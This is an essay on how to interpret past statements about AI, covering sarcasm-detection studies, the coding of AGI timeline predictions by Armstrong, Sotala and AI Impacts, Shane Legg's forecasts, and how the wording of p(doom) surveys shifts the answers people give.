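People in experiments produce sarcasm on request. To build *iSarcasm*, a dataset of real posts, Oprea and Magdy (2019) instead asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. One tweet thanked somebody for being so entertaining at a book signing. The user explained that an author had berated them there. Like Grice's remark about the "fine friend", the tweet reads as sarcastic only to people who know what happened.

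Users sent in 1,236 sarcastic tweets, of which 777 survived quality checks and a linguist's review of the explanations. Oprea and Magdy then showed part of the collection to outside readers, three for each tweet, and took the majority verdict:

| | Readers judged it sarcastic | Readers judged it not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

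The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic were not (45%). They also disagreed with each other, even though Oprea and Magdy had chosen readers of the same gender and from the same country to minimize differences in how they defined sarcasm. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair of readers.

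People who quote alarming posts have reason to worry about the 30% figure, but the 45% figure is a problem for the author's defenders, because readers who say "this was obviously a joke" are also often wrong.

How much either error matters depends on how common jokes are. These readers called 70% of the sarcastic tweets sarcastic, and 13% of the others. A verdict of "sarcastic" therefore multiplies the odds that the author was joking by about five, and "not sarcastic" cuts them to about a third. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) cites earlier work that puts the usual share of sarcasm at 8–12%. If 10% of the posts in a venue are sarcastic and readers make the same errors there, only about 4% of the posts they take seriously will be jokes, but 63% of the posts they take for jokes will be serious. If half of the posts are sarcastic,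 26% of the posts they take seriously will be jokes.

Taking people at their word works well in most venues, but a reader who sees a single line out of context may not know that it came from a chat room where everyone was joking.

Explicit irony labels help readers only if they are copied along with the text. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older collection of tweets, from which researchers had removed tags such as "#sarcasm" before annotators judged them. The annotators called 58% of the originally tagged tweets non-sarcastic. Some of those judgments may have been right, since people also use the tag to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!". But many authors had presumably used the tag to mark their irony, and most readers missed the irony without it. None of the tweets that authors supplied for iSarcasm had ever had such a tag.

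### Readers from different backgrounds

Some computer scientists now record who the readers were when they disagree about irony, and treat the disagreement as information rather than as a mistake by the minority. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which programs had to predict how each individual reader would label a text. For one of its datasets, 506 people judged irony in 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. Another contains replies to imagined situations, rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. Raters disagreed about even very simple replies. In one situation, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi", which two raters gave a 1, one a 2 and another a 3.

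One team in the competition gave its program the readers' age, gender, nationality and ethnicity, and found that nationality and ethnicity improved the predictions most. That improvement may still have been small, and the team warned against relying on such features. Older evidence points the same way. In a 2016 study that Oprea and Magdy recount, Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already judged. The Indian and American readers disagreed with each other more than readers of the same nationality did. The Indian linguists also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did, so expertise in language did not make up for distance from the writers.

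*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses language models to imitate particular readers. The prompts describe a reader's gender, age, ethnicity and, for one of the irony datasets, nationality.

For a mailing list like SL4, the more important difference is surely whether a reader was a regular. An American who had read the list every day for two years would look almost identical in these datasets to an American journalist who arrived last week. Regulars probably understand the list's jokes better, since they know its habits, but the e-mail experiments suggest that people who know each other can be more confident without being more accurate.

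### Can language models do better?

A historian with a hundred thousand forum posts may want a program to separate the jokes from the claims, but early programs were bad at this. Oprea and Magdy scored programs with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sarcastic tweets that a program finds with the share of the tweets it flags that are sarcastic. On the iSarcasm dataset, the best program scored 0.364, while outside readers scored 0.616. The program found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but more than three quarters of the tweets it flagged were not sarcastic. The same program had scored 0.874 on an older dataset that relied on hashtags for its labels.

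Jang and Frassinelli tested three language models on about 7,000 replies in which both the writers and outside readers had rated the sarcasm. All three learned the outsiders' ratings better than the writers' own, by 0.03 to 0.05 in F-score, so they had apparently learned what sarcasm looks like to other people. The models also did worse on kinds of sarcasm that they hadn't trained on. Sarcasm on debate forums was aggressive, for example, whereas people on Twitter more often made fun of themselves.

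Those were small models. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports an average F-score of about 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a standard collection of dialogue, but other people had supplied the labels there too. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and late-2026 models are far more capable, so its score is a poor guide to their performance.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tasks for language models, includes a harder test based on authors' own labels. It uses Reddit comments whose authors ended them with "/s", a common sign for sarcasm, alongside comments without it. Many comments in the original collection make sense only with the picture or article they responded to. To get comments that a model could understand alone, the designers kept only those that were at least 100 characters long and had a reply, which left 679 out of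 64,666. This crude filter must have removed many clear comments, but the designers evidently thought that a short comment without its context was often not a fair test.

Better models will not remove this difficulty, because sometimes the words fit both readings. A model given the whole archive is more likely to find the intended meaning than one given a single post. Anyone who uses a model for this should still check a sample of its interpretations against what the writers say they meant.

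### What a historian can read that these readers could not

The tweets in iSarcasm are about 20 words long, and the outside readers did not know the people who wrote them. A historian can read the whole thread, including replies from people who knew the author, and what the author wrote the week before. None of these experiments measured how much this context helps a patient reader, so their error rates do not apply directly to careful historical work.

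Some evidence suggests that an author's other writing helps identify sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, collected tweets that their writers had tagged as sarcastic or ironic, removed the tags, and mixed in tweets that had never had one. A program given only an author's earlier tweets, without the one it had to classify, reached an F-score of 0.922. A program given only the tweet itself scored 0.863, and one given both scored 0.934.

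The same method did poorly when outside readers supplied the labels. On a second set of tweets, the programs that used only the author's history scored at most 0.546. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled those tweets by their authors' tags, the best score rose to 0.827. An author's history was much more informative about what the author meant than about how strangers would read it.

The programs mostly learned who tends to be sarcastic. That gives a historian a useful prior, but it doesn't identify which sentences were sarcastic, and people who tag their own sarcasm may be easier to predict than people who don't. Oprea and Magdy also cite earlier research in which authors and audiences still disagreed about sarcasm when the audience had context.

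In some ways the readers in these studies had an easier task than a historian does. They knew to look for sarcasm, which someone searching an archive for predictions may not be thinking about. They also lived at the same time as the writers. And because the researchers needed a right answer, they asked for messages that were either sarcastic or not, so the experiments don't show how well readers recognise an author who was half serious or just trying out a claim.

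### Quotation out of context

Most people come across an old post as a quotation that somebody else chose. Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, studies contextomy, which means quoting someone but leaving out words that would have changed how people understood the rest. The journalist Milton Mayer coined the term to describe the methods of Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

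An advertisement for the thriller *Seven* quoted a critic out of context. The critic had written that the opening credits were "a small masterpiece of dementia", but the advertisement quoted only "a small masterpiece", as though the critic had meant the film. Careful readers usually start by checking that a quotation is accurate, but that would not have revealed the problem, because every quoted word was genuine.

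McGlone reports in *Quoted Out of Context* (2005) that quoting someone out of context gives people a false impression of what the person meant, and can later distort how they read the same words in their original setting. A reader who first saw a sentence quoted as proof of fanaticism may therefore still take its author for a fanatic after reading the full post.

It is less clear how long this effect lasts or how general it is. Psychologists have often found that people continue to rely on a false report about an event after somebody retracts it, but the evidence is mixed on whether retracted claims continue to affect impressions of a person. Restoring context also differs from retracting a claim because the author did write the words. The reader has to reinterpret them rather than discard them, which may well be harder.

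Reading order therefore matters when studying what AI risk writers believed. A researcher who has already seen a famous quotation is badly placed to judge the post it came from. It would be better to give the whole post to several people who have never seen the quotation and ask them what the author believed.

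## Collections that turn scattered predictions into dates

A panel of fresh readers might settle one disputed post, but nobody can assemble a panel for every remark a field made over sixty years. Researchers who want to know what a whole field expected usually code its statements. They reduce each prediction of human-level AI, a machine about as good as a person at thinking, to a year. A coder who turns "within thirty years, with luck" into a number has to decide what the writer meant, and later users of the number rely on that decision without seeing the sentence.

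### How the collection came about

One widely used collection began when the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, going back to 1950. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They counted 95 as timeline predictions, which give some idea of when human-level AI will arrive. The others included plans, scenarios and arguments that AI is impossible. The sources they cite include academic papers, books, a 1994 newsgroup posting and an unpublished manuscript of Armstrong's.

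Some predictions needed no interpretation. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil had written that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which means conversing like a human. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 needed a lot, because a coder has to read his paper closely to work out what would count as one.

Armstrong and Sotala mainly wanted testable claims, so they accepted that authors might reject the claims extracted from their work. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain logical statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala suggested replacing this with the claim that self-reference will cause problems for programmers. That may be a better prediction, but a historian can't use it as a record of what Lucas believed, because his own claim was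 much stronger.

Qualifications also disappear easily. The paper's introduction gives Alan Turing's 1950 prediction as a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, but a list of examples on the next page gives it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".

### Armstrong's rules

Armstrong went through the 95 timeline predictions himself and gave each a single year, which he called the median estimate. He published his rules when he put the data online. If a predictor gave a range, he took its midpoint, rounded down. If they named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's answer. He didn't correct the dates of people who had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, since there were few of each and their numbers were about equal.

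That left phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", which could be ranges or deadlines. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and judged which was meant. If someone wrote "within thirty years" in 2000, reading it as a deadline gives 2030, while reading it as a range gives a midpoint of 2015. For "during this century", the two readings are about fifty years apart.

Most of the predictors did not say when their credence reached 0.5, although the word "median" suggests that they did. Someone who says "between 2020 and 2060" may think the 2020s much more likely than the 2050s, in which case the midpoint, 2040, is later than their median.

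One entry was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as a non-expert prediction and told readers that he no longer stood by the date. The paper also cites his 2007 manuscript as an example of a prediction based simply on the predictor's feelings. He coded the entry correctly, since 2207 is what he had written, but anyone who read the spreadsheet as a list of what people believed in 2012 would have been wrong about him. Other predictors may have changed their minds too, and readers know that Armstrong did only because he was coding his own prediction.

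Oprea and Magdy could compare several readers' judgments of each tweet, but Armstrong coded the predictions alone, so we don't know how much a second coder's years would have differed from his. He tried to find out by releasing a version of the data without his estimates and asking others to choose their criteria in advance, code the predictions themselves and report the results whether or not they matched his.

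### Two bounds instead of one date

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, analyzed the data with a different method. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes two measures. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year for which a statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year for which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. A statement can have one or both.

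Suppose that someone wrote each of the following sentences in 2010. The sentences are AI Impacts' own examples, and the years follow from the two sets of rules:

| Sentence | Armstrong's median | maxIY | minPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | no rule covers it | 2080 | none |
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |
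| "AI will come within about 100 years" | 2060 as a range, 2110 as a deadline | none | 2110 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 2505 as a range, 3000 as a deadline | none | 3000 |

AI Impacts doubts that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" mean dates fifty years apart, as Armstrong's midpoint rule can suggest. MinPY assigns 2110 to both sentences. But it does badly on the sentence that gives the year 3000, whose author presumably expected AI long before then and picked that year to make the claim safe. Anyone who sees only "3000" in a spreadsheet will take the author for an extreme sceptic.

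The two measures are best understood as bounds on the year in which a writer's credence passes 0.5. If that credence rises steadily over time, the year can't be earlier than maxIY or later than minPY. A missing bound means that the writer's sentence sets no limit on that side. The writer's real view may be far from either bound, because people often answer a question about a year that someone else chose. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 and is asked whether there will be AI in 2060. They say yes, and the coder records 2060.

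The bounds are the safer guide to what an author believed because they add less to what the author wrote. Armstrong's single year is more convenient, but it often contains a guess that the user can't see.

### What the recoding changed

AI Impacts also cleaned the list, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing entries.

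The cleaning hardly changed the typical date. The median of Armstrong's estimates was 2030 both before and after it. By AI Impacts' own measures, the median maxIY was 2033 and the median minPY was 2037. These figures describe what people said between the 1950s and the early 2010s, so they aren't suitable for forecasting AI now.

The medians agree so well partly because a median depends on the order of the entries. Moving a prediction from 2110 to 2060 doesn't change the median if both years are later than it. Means are much less stable. Cleaning the data raised Armstrong's mean from 2040 to 2046, and the mean was 2067 for both minPY and maxIY. One entry, a 2012 prediction of the year 3012, raises the mean of a set of 65 by about 15 years. We can therefore say fairly safely that the typical public prediction fell in the 2030s, but it is much less safe to quote one person's coded year as that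 person's belief.

Both codings also cast doubt on the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. If they did, their predictions might express hope more than belief. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for AI (r = −0.017).

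Even careful coders make mistakes with labels. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) plotted the cleaned data with a caption that swapped the definitions of minPY and maxIY. The funder Coefficient Giving later reproduced the chart and caption in a report. A reader who trusted the caption would have mistaken each person's upper bound for their lower one.

### The mistake about experts

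Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. They found that the two sets looked alike and concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. For example, 21 expert predictions (34%) and 13 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away.

Four years later Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traces the finding to a column headed "expert authority", one of several that recorded how the predictor had arrived at a date. The label apparently covered experts who relied on their own intuition without giving reasons, and also non-experts who relied on what experts said. An expert who offered a model or an argument didn't get the label, and so was counted as a non-expert. Exactly 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not. Sotala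 thought this must have been what happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the statistician I. J. Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Grace notes that this overlap makes agreement between the groups less surprising, though it made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

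Armstrong then compared groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation. Of the predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions by everyone else put AGI more than 75 years away, but only 8% of those by AGI researchers did. The groups seem to differ, but they are very small. Among predictions made since 2000, the cleaned data had 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and six each by futurists and others.

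This shows that a mistake can arise even after everyone has read the original texts correctly, though not that the experts were right. Two people who had worked with the data misread "expert authority", which was the project's own shorthand. Grace could find the error because they had published the spreadsheet.

### Who chooses to make predictions

A collection can misrepresent the field even if every prediction in it is sincere and correctly coded, because most people never make a prediction in public. AI Impacts tested this by comparing the volunteered predictions with surveys of similar people.

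Three of the seven surveys gave clearly later dates than the statements. The median was 23 years later in William Bainbridge's survey, 11 years later among AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed, and 7 years later at a 2009 conference on AGI. The other four roughly matched the statements, though Kruel's interviews with AGI researchers gave a date two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at around a decade, but its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts it at less than a decade.

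This evidence is only suggestive. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 26 respondents for Bainbridge's survey and 21 for the conference survey. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison, and the groups were only roughly matched. Another flaw probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The surveys often asked for the year in which the chance of AI reaches 50%, but the coded statements are minPYs, which can be later than the year the speaker had in mind. The volunteered dates might have looked earlier still if coders could have recovered the speakers' actual 50% years.

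Armstrong and Sotala also found later dates in surveys than in statements, but AI Impacts objects that all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the statements were decades newer.

AI Impacts suggests that people who volunteer predictions might give earlier dates because people prefer to say surprising things, and because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Optimists are also more likely to join the field. Suppose that ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest may have no reason to.

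Coders can add to the problem by leaving out some answers. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a public bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original data included Kurzweil's yes but left out Kapor's no, which should have counted as a maxIY of 2029. The data also had several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Whoever recorded them kept only the people who chose 70 years, so the result depends largely on the year in the question.

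People with early dates also had reasons to keep quiet. In a comment under a 2009 blog post, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the following year, wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence. He added that they avoided mentioning AGI in their papers because they feared colleagues would think them cranks. If many such people existed, the archive is missing early dates as well as late ones. The surveys suggest that the bias towards early dates was stronger, at least on average.

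Optimists may be more likely to speak up, but that doesn't mean they are wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated AI most. Company leaders, who often volunteer predictions, were only slightly too optimistic, so their statements were more accurate than most forecasts even though they were a poor sample of opinion.

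### Coding Shane Legg

Legg is a good test of the rules because he has published dates for AGI for many years, usually with probabilities. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

AI Impacts' rules give Legg's prediction a minPY of 2028 and no maxIY, since he named no date before which AGI was unlikely. Armstrong's rules give 2028 if the coder treats the prediction as a deadline, or 2027 if they take the midpoint between the statement and the deadline. Both methods discard the 65%, so Legg would have received the same code if he had said 51% or 99%.

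The word "minimal" matters more to Legg's prediction than a difference of one year. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking a typical person can do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he distinguished this from full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

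If "human-level AI" in the spreadsheet means minimal AGI, Legg's entry is 2028. If it means full AGI, a coder could add three to six years and get 2031 to 2034, or 2032 by Armstrong's midpoint rule. But that would combine a probability from November 2026 with an interval from a year earlier, which Legg may since have revised, so it would be better to leave the entry for full AGI blank.

Others define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Armstrong's rule would turn that into 2028, the same entry as Legg's. But by AGI Hassabis means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, for which he proposes an "Einstein Test". That sounds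 much closer to Legg's full AGI, so the two men could easily disagree by several years even though their entries match.

The same difficulty affects claims that Legg has been consistent. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. When he worked out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2028. Legg has since told TIME that he first made this prediction more than two decades ago.

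Legg's date has stayed at 2028, but it was an average in 2009 and a 50% point in 2011, and he may not have meant the same machine throughout. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of lowering the bar. In 2023 Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. According to Marcus, the two had discussed a more demanding standard 18 months earlier, which included reliability comparable to or beyond that of human intelligence. Legg's defenders can reply that his 2009 phrase, "roughly human level", never required more than a typical person's ability. The phrase fits both accounts, so it doesn't settle whether he lowered the bar.

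Careless coding can distort a prediction more than an ambiguous definition can. In the 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, a page on a website that tracks AGI predictions, lists 2018 as his predicted arrival date and marks the prediction as incorrect. The page states that he gave a distribution rather than a single date, and its quotation from him does not appear in the interview it cites. Both Armstrong's rules and AI Impacts' would have given 2028 as his date.

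Legg's likeliest year, 2025, has passed. In 2009 he joked that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. But Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in September 2026 Legg himself called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. An essay he co-signed that month defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a more demanding standard than minimal AGI. A coder who recorded only "2025" would count his prediction as a failure, although the range he gave with it runs to 2036.

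## Surveys and interviews on what a casually stated probability means

Legg's forecasts of AGI came with dates, but statements about how dangerous AI is often have neither a date nor a clear event. People give a p(doom), a probability that AI causes a catastrophe, in interviews, forum comments and conversations at parties, and others then repeat the number for years. A reader who wants to know what someone believed has to ask whether "my p(doom) is 20%" reports a credence of 0.2, and if so, in what event. Surveys help because researchers can vary one part of a question and see how much the answers change.

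### The event, the period and the condition

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop AI companies, keeps a *List of p(doom) values*, which defines p(doom) as the probability of very bad outcomes, such as human extinction, as a result of AI. Most often that means AI taking over from humanity, but it can also mean a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war. People disagree about how bad an outcome must be to count as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked forum users for the mildest scenario they would count, and the early answers varied widely.

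Paul Christiano avoided the problem in a 2023 post by giving separate probabilities for separate events. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces two of them. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom). Adding them would double-count some outcomes, since if most humans die, humanity has probably also ruined its future. Both numbers also assume that someone builds the powerful AI, so neither is his overall probability of catastrophe.

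Other people give a single p(doom) that blends their probabilities for different outcomes. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, had seen people give a p(doom) of 45% when they seemed to put extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50%. The 45% is then a rough compromise and not the probability of any particular outcome.

The period can matter even more than the event. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, present an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions. Karger describes a project that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The researchers also asked about the next 1,000 years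 and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI causing the human population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group now said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Anyone who quoted a sceptic's 0.1% as proof of a calm view of AI would be badly wrong about that person, who mostly expected the trouble to come later or to stop short of extinction. (The researchers changed the period and the outcomes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.)

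Someone can give two different probabilities for the same catastrophe without changing their mind if one of them is conditional. AI Impacts keeps a list of estimates and the events they refer to, with two entries from 2020 for the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity does not survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than us appears this century. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without killing everyone. If both entries describe roughly the same catastrophe, they are consistent as long as Ord thought the chance of such an intelligence appearing was about 50%, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Someone who saw only the numbers might think he had changed his mind or contradicted himself.

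### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously, even when the event and the period stay fixed. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity brought together superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose medians were close to the experts'. The graduates' median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which the experts put at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

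The institute then asked people from the same sample the question in another form. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the answer for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000.

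Many of the graduates probably thought extinction was very unlikely and looked for a number that seemed very unlikely on the scale they were given. They probably did not have a definite credence that one of these questions measured correctly. Five looks small on a scale that runs to 100, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 looks huge next to the odds of being struck by lightning. Someone who thinks extinction is about as far-fetched as a given baby becoming president will write down odds of one in millions.

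The institute had changed both the format and the examples at once. In the comments under its announcement, one reader blamed the percentages, which people mostly see in everyday cases between 1% and 99%. Another suspected the rare examples. To find out which change mattered, this reader proposed showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others odds with ordinary examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five.

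An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts were probably less easily swayed by being asked for odds, because most of them already had considered views and superforecasters are used to switching between odds and percentages. A critic replied that the effect was so large that even a much weaker version among experts would transform the debate. If asking for odds lowered their answers by a factor of only a thousand, people would be quoting a typical expert at something like 1 in 50,000 instead of 2%.

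Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, addresses the same worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and she thinks it would be strange if many people believed those numbers while hardly anyone believed 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, when they should have given lower ones if more thought led people to the tiny numbers. As of October 2025, she knew of only one study that had found the effect.

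Her point about whole numbers addresses a claim about rounding, but her critics claim that people thinking in percentages say 5% when they mean "extremely unlikely but not impossible". The rest of the distribution is better evidence that respondents meant their numbers literally, because nobody says 50% to mean "practically never". However, it supports a literal reading of the high answers more than of the 5% ones. If one group of researchers is seriously worried and another is dismissive, a survey could easily contain many sincere answers of 20% alongside many 5% answers from people who meant a probability close to zero.

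There is some indirect evidence about people who know the subject. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, converts participants' answers into yearly risks. Over the whole period to 2100, the lowest 5% of nonzero answers amount to a risk of extinction from AI of roughly one in a million or less. So some participants did give tiny numbers when they meant them. But nobody has shown how the same experts would have answered if they had been shown the examples about lightning and presidents.

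The graduates' lower answer is not necessarily the true one either. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Asking the question may therefore raise the credence it is supposed to measure. Karger said in his interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute plans to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, that of a lightning strike, which would at least spare them from inventing a number.

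### How AI researchers answered different wordings

In Grace's 2023 survey, her team randomly gave each of the 2,778 respondents one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across the three groups, the median probability was 5% that future AI advances would cause it, 5% that they would cause it within the next 100 years, and 10% that it would result from humans being unable to control advanced AI.

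The question about the narrowest cause got the highest median. Any catastrophe that happens because humans can't control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have made loss of control easier to imagine. The doubling of the median also exaggerates the difference in answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. People like round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes one half.

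Compared with the 750,000-fold drop among the graduates, this is impressively stable. But Grace changed a few words and kept the percentages, so her survey doesn't test what the institute tested. On another subject, a change in wording greatly changed the same researchers' answers. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 when they were asked about machines outperforming humans at every task, but the date was 2116 when they were asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable. Tasks and occupations are arguably different things, but surely not different enough to justify a 69-year gap.

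Grace also acknowledges that she doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She chose the broad wording because she also cares about futures in which people survive but have no power. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem to worry more about those. A newspaper that reports "a 5% risk of extinction" is therefore describing a belief that many respondents may not hold.

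Critics also suspect that the survey leans towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to the framing of the survey's questions and to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Grace replies that worried people can't be driving the result, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample, but it makes the numbers harder to read as beliefs. "Very little" included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, and they probably came up with their answers on the spot.

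Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted one of Grace's questions for the audience of a talk by Soares at Harvard. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and had them choose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer was 40–60% before and 60–80% after. Kestin and Soares summarise the later answer as 70%, the middle of the range, though nobody could choose 70% itself. Only one range was below 5%, so someone who believed 4% and someone who believed 1 in 15 million would have ticked the same box. Most of the gap between this audience's answer and the AI researchers' 5% probably comes from who chose to attend, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, but quoting the "70%" without the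 added assumption would overstate what even this audience thought.

Their survey suggests that familiarity with the subject makes a person's stated probability more stable. After an event of about an hour, 60% of those who had known little about the subject moved to a higher range. Of the ten self-described experts, eight gave the same answer as before and two gave a lower one. Ten people is a very small sample, and the survey tested the effect of an argument rather than of wording, but the result fits the institute's guess that people with settled views are harder to influence.

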